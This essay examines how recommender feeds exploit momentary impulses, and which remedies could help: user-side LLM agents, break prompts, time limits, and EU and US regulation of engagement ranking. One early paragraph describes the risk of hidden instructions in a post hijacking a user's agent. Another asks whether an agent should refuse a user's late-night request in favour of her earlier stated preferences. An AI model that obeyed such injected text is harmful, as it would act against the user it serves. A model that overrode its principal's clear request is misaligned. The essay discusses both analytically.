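Compass works around YouTube's recommender. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the platform's recommender with an agent, a program that uses a language model to search and act for its user. Today's recommenders learn what a video is like largely from who watched it, so they need records of everyone's behaviour, which only the platform has. A language model can examine the video itself and compare it with a written description of what the user wants, so in principle Ruth could run her own agent.

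Lazar and colleagues say such an agent needs a description of the user's preferences that the user can read and correct, a record of what it has already shown, and a way to find and rank candidate items. In her description, Ruth might ask for beginners' guitar lessons on weeknights and no more than three gossip clips. If the agent showed her a fourth, she could ask why and change the wording. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) calls these agents "Attention Guardians" and expects the major platforms to block them, which would make open networks such as Mastodon the easiest place to start.

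Researchers have begun to build agents that act on the user's behalf. *InstructAgent* (Xu, 2025) places an agent between the user and the platform's recommender to shield the user. Xu also assembled four datasets that pair recommendation records with user instructions, and reports a weaker echo-chamber effect and better results for less active users, whom ordinary recommenders tend to neglect. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) uses agents to build a recommender on the user's side without collecting additional data. Good results on stored records are encouraging, but they can't show how someone would feel after an agent had run their feed for a month.

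The proposal has some problems. Many people like feeds because they require no effort, and Lazar and colleagues concede that they have no easy solution. A post could also contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent, which would have a detailed description of Ruth and might be able to act in her name. Lazar and colleagues answer that this risk is serious but not clearly worse than the present situation. That seems to understate it, since today's feeds can tempt Ruth but can't send messages for her. According to *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), services may also find new ways to manipulate agents once they compete for agents' choices instead of people's clicks, and an agent may misread what its user meant.

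An agent also needs a rule for conflicting instructions. At 11.45 pm, Ruth might type "forget the guitar, show me gossip". If the agent always follows the latest instruction, it serves her momentary self, as the old feed did. If it keeps to what she wrote on Saturday, it has to refuse a clear request from the person it works for. Lazar and colleagues suggest treating some preferences as near-absolute constraints and others as much softer. Ruth would then have to decide in advance which of these preferences she could still override late at night.

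### Stopping points and breaks

Some changes to a feed, such as removing autoplay and endless scrolling, don't restrict what users can choose later. Autoplay starts the next video automatically, and endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where readers would once have stopped. Without these features, users can still watch or read as much as they like, but they have to do something to get more.

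In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of wanted and unwanted videos, Ruth watches an average of nine videos after she has had enough at a moreishness of 0.9, and the session is worth 1 to her. Suppose the app now stops after randomly chosen videos and asks whether she wants to go on. If she thinks about the question, she uses system 2 at a point where she otherwise would not have, but nothing changes if she swipes it away without thinking.

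| App asks after | Unwanted videos if she always thinks | Value | Unwanted videos if she swipes half the questions away | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No videos | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| One video in ten | 4.3 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| One video in three | 1.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Every video | 0 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

Even a question that she ignores half the time recovers most of the lost value if it appears often enough. But interruptions are annoying, and the table doesn't include this. If each interruption counted as a loss of 0.3, and she always considered the question, asking after every third video would be slightly better than asking after every video. People may also learn to swipe the question away faster the more often they see it. Barua and colleagues cite earlier studies in which overly intrusive interventions caused frustration and resistance.

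Many platforms already offer reminders to take a break, which users have to set up themselves. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, propose that the platform learn when to suggest them. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Viewing grows as long as there is interest to feed on, but it also uses that interest up, much as foxes that eat too many rabbits eventually starve. A break lets the interest recover. If a share p of a user's requests leads to a break instead of a video, the rate of requests settles at:

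Rate = (γ/δ) × 1/(1 − p) × (1 − α/(β(1 − p)))

Here α is how fast the user drifts away without good recommendations, β is how strongly good ones bring them back, γ is how fast interest recovers, and δ is how fast viewing uses up that interest. Suppose β is four times α, and γ/δ is 8 requests a day. Without breaks, Ruth makes 6 requests a day and gets 6 videos. If half of her requests lead to a break, she makes 8 requests a day and gets 4 videos. Breaks raise her request rate only if β is more than twice α, so they work best for the most compelling feeds.

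In tests that combined two real datasets with simulated behaviour, the method clearly did better than short-sighted alternatives. These tests don't show how live users would respond, and the equations assume that people take the breaks. The method is also designed to maximise how often people interact with the platform over the long run. Ruth might welcome fewer videos, but a company using this method would suggest a break when it expected that to bring her back more often, whether or not she needed to sleep.

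### Who can lift a limit

Unlike a reminder, a commitment device makes the later choice harder or impossible. The best evidence here that such devices work comes from Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment. Limits that most people couldn't lift until the next day reduced phone use, and few people opted out. How well a limit works depends a great deal on how easily the person can lift it.

Suppose Ruth sets the app to close at 11.30 pm. On an ordinary night, another hour of clips would give her 6 units of pleasure but take away 9 the next day by making her tired. After a terrible day, the clips would cheer her up and give her 14. On Saturday morning, she would want the limit to apply on ordinary nights but not on terrible ones. But at 11.30 pm, present bias makes her count the next day's tiredness at half its value, 4.5, so she wants to lift the limit every time. The table shows the results,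 valued as she would value them on Saturday morning, if one night in ten is terrible.

| How she can lift the limit | Ordinary night | Terrible night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, with no effort | −3 | +5 | −2.2 |
| At once, with effort that costs her 1 | −4 | +4 | −3.2 |
| At once, with effort that costs her 2 | 0 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Only from the next day | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effort might be walking to the kitchen for the phone or copying out a long sentence. If its burden on her is 2, it stops her on ordinary nights but not on terrible ones, for much the same reason that the small click helped in Shirali's model. An obstacle that is too small is worse than none, because it annoys her every night without stopping her. A company would also struggle to find the right size, since the same obstacle is harder for some people than for others and gets easier with practice.

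If there is a delay, so that lifting the limit takes effect only tomorrow, the pleasure and the tiredness both lie in the future, and she has no reason to lift it for an ordinary night. The length of delay she needs depends on how long "now" lasts for her. If the pull of the next clip fades within ten minutes, a ten-minute wait may be enough, and on a terrible night it would be far easier on her than a wait until morning.

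Ruth could also give the key to someone else. Unlike a fixed obstacle, a friend who knows her can tell a terrible day from an ordinary one. But the friend, like the wife of Parfit's Russian socialist, then has to decide whether to follow Ruth's earlier wishes or her current ones. Barua and colleagues suggest that a trusted person could use simulated engagement to shape someone else's feed, as a parent might for a child or an adult for an elderly parent. A controlling partner or a disapproving family could use the same tool, and the person whose feed it was might never notice. Schelling's worry about people who bind themselves "voluntarily" under pressure applies to any limit that somebody else can set or enforce.

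The company is a poor choice to control a user's limits, because it gains whenever a limit is loosened. Lazar and colleagues warn that agents, which might seem more neutral, could become another way for technology companies to control people's lives in more detail. For most adults, it is probably safest to control their own limits and accept some delay or effort in changing them. Tightening a limit could take effect at once, and loosening it later. The limit should also be as narrow as possible. Ruth wants to block the feed at 11.30, but not the messages in which her friends arrange rehearsals.

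Ruth can also be wrong when she sets the limit. She might feel guilty that morning and overestimate how much the clips tire her. Suppose an extra hour makes the next day only 4 worse for her. An ordinary night of clips is then worth +2 to her, and she loses this if she keeps to the limit. If she has noticed by 11.30 how little the clips tire her, she will lift the limit, but the 2 units of effort this takes will cancel out the gain. In the app's records, this looks the same as weak self-control, because in both cases she keeps lifting a limit she set herself.

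A company could ask a user each morning whether she is glad she kept or lifted her time limit the night before. If she is usually glad that she lifted it, it was probably a bad limit. If she is usually sorry that she lifted it, it was too easy to lift.

Ruth's aims may also change, which is a reason for limits to expire. But Brown suggests that an authentic life may require some commitment to one's desires, and that someone who chose a new self to become every week would hardly seem authentic. If Ruth had to renew a limit every night, the decision would fall to the same momentary self it was meant to restrain. If the limit lasted until she remembered to cancel it, it could still hold her in December to a plan she had made in January and since calmly given up. If it ran for a month and the service then asked her on a Saturday morning whether to continue, she would have to live with a mistake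 for a few weeks at most.

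## Commercial incentives and legal limits on engagement ranking

The company loses viewing time every night that a time limit closes Ruth's feed at 11.30. How a company makes money partly determines whether it offers such tools or ranks videos by what people endorse on reflection.

### Advertising, subscription and the users who stay

An app that sells advertising earns as much from the videos a user watches after she has had enough as from the ones she wanted to watch. A subscription service gets the same fee however long she watches, and loses it only if she decides the service isn't worth the price.

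Kleinberg and colleagues' model of wanted and unwanted videos illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose again that a session contains ten wanted videos worth 2 each, and that the company can change only how gripping the feed is. Half of its potential users have poor alternatives to the app, worth 0.5 for every video they would watch, and half have good ones, worth 1.5. Everyone correctly judges what a session is worth to them, and nobody opens the app if it would leave them worse off.

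| Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Who opens the app if it is free | Videos shown per potential user | Highest subscription revenue per potential user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Everyone | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 13 | Everyone | 13 | 6.75 |
| 0.9 | 19 | People with poor alternatives | 9.5 | 5.25 |
| 29/30 | 39 | People with poor alternatives | 19.5 | 0.25 |

The last column is in units of value and assumes the company charges everyone the same price per session. When p is 0, a session is worth 15 to people with poor alternatives and 5 to the others, so the company earns the most by charging 15 and selling only to the first group, which is half of the users.

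Subscription revenue falls at every step, because people will pay less for a session that wastes more of their time. Advertising revenue depends on the number of videos shown. It rises at first, drops when people with good alternatives leave, then climbs to its highest level. A company that tried 0.9 and lost half its users might retreat to 0.75 and conclude that restraint earns more. If it had gone past 0.9, it would have earned 50% more than at 0.75, entirely from people with little else to do, perhaps because they are lonely or ill, or are teenagers with nowhere to go in the evening. A session would be worth 0.5 to them, down from 13.5.

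Subscriptions also have problems. At a price of 15, no one with a good alternative subscribes, even though they would have gained from a free app. Real subscribers also forget to cancel, and a service may still try to increase viewing hours if heavy viewers are more likely to renew.

### Whether serving the long-term self pays

If people eventually leave feeds they regret, a company that serves their long-term selves should do well in the end. Some company tests support this. When Facebook sent fewer irrelevant notifications and YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, use fell at first and later rose. But Facebook softened its demotion of posts that were "bad for the world" after people opened the app less often.

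Restraint is profitable when users notice a problem, blame the app for it and have a better alternative, and when the company waits long enough to see the result. Ruth, however, enjoys each gossip clip and blames herself when she is tired the next day, so she is unlikely to leave the app.

Competition can make restraint even less rewarding. Suppose Ruth watches twenty videos a night on each of two apps, and one adds stopping points. She now watches ten videos there and spends the saved time on the other app. The company that added stopping points loses half its advertising revenue from her, and she gets no more sleep. If both apps added them, she would sleep earlier, but both companies would lose revenue, so neither has much reason to propose it.

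### Staying because everyone else does

People can also be stuck with a product they would rather nobody used. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students stayed on. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But to have everyone at their university deactivated, including themselves, students would have paid an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

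These answers are consistent if having TikTok is better than being the only person without it, but worse than nobody having it. A student who is the only one to quit misses the jokes and plans that everyone else shares. The estimates that value a single platform at $50 billion or more a year to its American users measure what each person would lose by leaving while others stay, so they count the harm of being left out as a benefit of the platform.

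College students may depend on shared apps more than most people, and four weeks is a short time to find other ways of keeping in touch. The result still matters for the argument about selves, because even a student with perfect self-control would be caught in this trap. Neither time limits nor a feed ranked by reflective preferences would free that student, since on reflection the student wants other people to leave too. Only a rule or agreement that covers many people at once could bring that about.

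### The European case against TikTok's feed

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must also assess the risks their services create for users and society and take reasonable steps to reduce them, but the Act doesn't set a ranking formula. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

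In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over what it calls addictive design. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists the features concerned as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system. In April the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little to assess and reduce the risk of children under 13 using Facebook and Instagram. In July it issued further preliminary findings against TikTok, on the protection of minors.

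The findings of 6 November concern the ranking in TikTok's "For You" feed more directly. The Commission objects that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed shows, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials believe this is the first enforcement action anywhere to challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Because their complaint is about repetition, they deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists.

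The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach. TikTok already has a "Not interested" button, but officials told journalists that it stops working after a while. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". None of these findings is final, and the companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. Outsiders can't yet judge the Commission's tests because it keeps the methods secret to stop platforms from preparing for them.

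Removing viewing time from the ranking score could change which clip Ruth sees first. In the first scoring example, the gossip clip beat the guitar lesson by 1.47 to 0.64. Without the points for watching to the end, the lesson wins by 0.44 to 0.27. But the company could then raise the weight on comments, which also favours gossip. If a comment counted for about nine times as much as a like, the gossip clip would rank first again, and X has given replies an even higher weight relative to likes. Viewing time might also still affect the order without a weight of its own, if a model used past viewing time to predict likes.

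The legal case rests on harm to health, regardless of what users want on reflection. Avoiding harm can conflict with giving users what they want, since someone who feels wretched may explicitly ask for sad videos, and someone with an eating disorder may ask for videos about weight loss. A feed that followed these requests would give more weight to explicit preferences but could still lead users down a rabbit hole. The Commission would then need to rely on the duty to reduce risk as well as its demand for better signals. Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

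### A stricter rule for minors

Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms to protect minors, and in 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on what it expects. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), under the guidelines platforms should not use implicit engagement signals for minors unless doing so is in the child's best interests, and should rely more on signals such as survey answers and chosen topics.

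The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would turn much of this into binding law. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, describes what Article 10 would require of recommenders for anyone under 18:

- They must give "priority and primary weight" to preferences the user has explicitly stated.
- Recommendations driven by implicit signals from the minor's behaviour must be off by default.
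- They must not use personal data from outside the service.
- They must not expose minors to risky suggestions, including ones that become risky through repetition.

Companies would also have to evaluate their recommenders by quality, safety and mental-health outcomes. Officials told journalists that the proposal would stop platforms from relying "solely" on engagement for children. The article Rijo describes is stricter, because it would require even a feed that combined viewing time with a few survey answers to exclude viewing time by default.

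Other articles of the proposal would restrict autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and rewards that users lose if they stay away. Children under 13 could not have their own social media accounts. Parents could set up limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with at most one hour of use a day. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, points out that parents could shorten the hour but not extend it, and that almost all of the proposal's rules cover how services work rather than what they show. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before any of this becomes law.

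### An off switch for adults

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to replace the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer law could therefore protect Ruth's decision to watch another clip, even though she pays nothing for it.

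For adults, the EU's proposed remedy is mainly the option to turn features off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) explains that Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt businesses and the consumer experience. Of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in to such features, but they are a select group, so the figure doesn't show what most users want.

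Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people turned against the law. The worry is reasonable, since many users never find the controls they already have. An off switch serves Ruth's long-term self if she uses it on Saturday morning and the setting lasts, but it leaves the decision to her momentary self if she can reverse it with one tap at midnight.

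The proposal also protects consumers whose judgement is impaired by their circumstances, but the test is strict. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes it as a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Recent bereavement might qualify, but being tired at 11 pm, when Ruth most needs protection, probably wouldn't.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that nobody can diagnose social media addiction and that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement. It argues that books and television might also be addictive under the proposal's definition. This is a good objection to the word "addiction" and to any fine that depended on showing a medical disorder, but a weaker objection to regulation. Allcott and colleagues' participants set limits on their own phones and kept them for weeks, which is evidence of a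 self-control problem whether or not anyone was ill. Regulators would still need a standard for "excessive" use, and the person's own considered judgement is easier to defend than a number of hours set by the EU.

If Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, it will apply 12 months after entering into force. In cases the Commission handles itself, fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

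### American states and courts

New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both define such a feed mainly as one that selects posts using information about the viewer, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the viewer has chosen to follow. The laws would probably also cover a feed that ranked videos by predicted answers to "Was this worth your time?", because those predictions also use such information. They therefore push companies towards simpler feeds for minors but give them little reason to build better personalised ones.

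American platforms can also invoke the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as protected expression when it reflects the platform's own standards. The Court left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A state may therefore have more freedom to restrict ranking by watch time than to require ranking by the state's idea of worthwhile content. In 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of its law, including the part on feeds, but blocked a rule about displaying like counts.

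Lawsuits over harm to individuals have also put pressure on companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded $6 million to the plaintiff, a young woman who had used them heavily since childhood. Such a verdict can make designs that hold users' attention expensive, but it doesn't specify what a feed should optimise instead. TikTok has reached a settlement in Alabama, but European officials said it "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

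### Requiring long-term value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes a more general aim, long-term user value, which it defines as outcomes that fit users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". Each platform could choose how to pursue it. As evidence of this value, platforms would look first to the preferences users express through controls and settings. Where these are missing, they could use the accounts people follow, survey answers, or predictions based on either explicit preferences or surveys. High engagement would never be sufficient evidence by itself.

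In comments on the EU's guidelines for minors, KGI asked the Commission to require this aim outright. The aim permits predictions, so a company could personalise Ruth's feed even if she seldom touches a setting. The American laws make such personalisation difficult for minors.

Its flexibility is also its main weakness, because a company could choose a survey question such as "Will you return for more like this?", which Ruth would answer in favour of gossip. The accounts she follows aren't independent evidence either. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched to X's algorithm began to follow more of the activists it showed them, so a platform could cite choices that its own ranking had encouraged.

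### Whose judgement each rule follows

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whose judgement mainly counts |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's demands on TikTok's feed | Preliminary findings | The user's, as stated, within limits set by experts on harm |
| KIDS Act rule on engagement signals | Proposal | The minor's, as stated |
| KIDS Act one-hour limit at 13 and 14 | Proposal | Lawmakers' and parents' |
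| Digital Fairness Act off switch | Proposal | The user's, at the moment they use the switch |
| New York and California feed laws | Passed in 2024 | Parents' |

None of these rules directly protects the future self. The KIDS Act comes closest, because it includes mental-health measures and addresses repetition. But a teenager who grew to love gossip without being harmed could truthfully state a preference for it, and the recommender would then have to give that preference primary weight.

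The case for protecting children is stronger than for adults. Children have less practice at judging how a feed affects them, and their considered views are less settled. A feed may influence them for decades, and the adult who lives with the results will be only weakly connected to the child who used it. Parents and schools already decide much for them. Students' wish for everyone to leave TikTok also suggests that peer pressure is a large part of the problem, and a common age limit reduces that pressure in a way one family's rule can't.

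These reasons weaken gradually with age, but the law has to set a fixed age. A 17-year-old may judge how to spend their evenings better than many adults do. Stating preferences explicitly can also be risky for teenagers if a parent can read them, for example for a gay teenager whose family disapproves of homosexuality.

Adults have some of the same problems. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were adults, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* names vulnerable adults alongside minors. But the permission to overrule minors doesn't extend to adults. An adult who has thought about it and wants two hours of gossip is entitled to it, so a legal limit of one hour would be hard to justify. A rule that ranking must ignore viewing time unless the user turns it on would overrule nobody and would only change who has to make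 the effort. If turning it on took effect the next day, Ruth could still have her old feed, but she couldn't bring it back immediately on an impulse at midnight.

The KIDS Act may indirectly change adults' feeds too. Galissaire notes that its design rules apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18. An adult who declines an age check could therefore get the teenager's feed, even if they declined only to avoid handing over identity documents.

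### How a regulator could check

A company can easily give stated preferences "primary weight" on paper while they have little effect on the ranking, so reading the weights is only a start for a regulator. Suppose it gives a stated-preference score a weight of 10 and the chance of watching to the end a weight of 2. If the preference scores of Ruth's candidate videos range only from 0.50 to 0.52, they can separate two videos by at most 0.2 points. If the chance of watching to the end ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, it can separate them by up to 1 point, so it decides most of the order despite its smaller weight. A regulator would learn more by measuring how often the order changes when a user's stated preferences change and everything else stays the same.

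Outside investigators can test whether a feed overrides a user's request without seeing the platform's code. An investigator could create two identical accounts, ask for guitar lessons and no gossip on each, then linger on every gossip clip on one account and skip them on the other. If gossip grew to 30% of the first feed and stayed at 5% of the second, viewing time would be overriding the request. Commission officials said they had enough information about TikTok without access to its exact algorithm. The KIDS Act would require large platforms to file audited compliance plans, which could include the results of such tests.

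These checks establish whether a feed follows instructions, but not whether people are better off. To measure that, a regulator needs comparison groups, which companies already have. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of its users. Those users included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A regulator that asked for such comparisons would have to exclude minors and end each comparison as soon as the protection was shown to work.

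Independent surveys of regret would be safer, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends them. But regret can fall because a feed has improved or because its users have come to want what it shows them. A survey could partly separate these causes by asking new users which interests they hope to gain or lose, then asking them again a year later and showing them their original answers.
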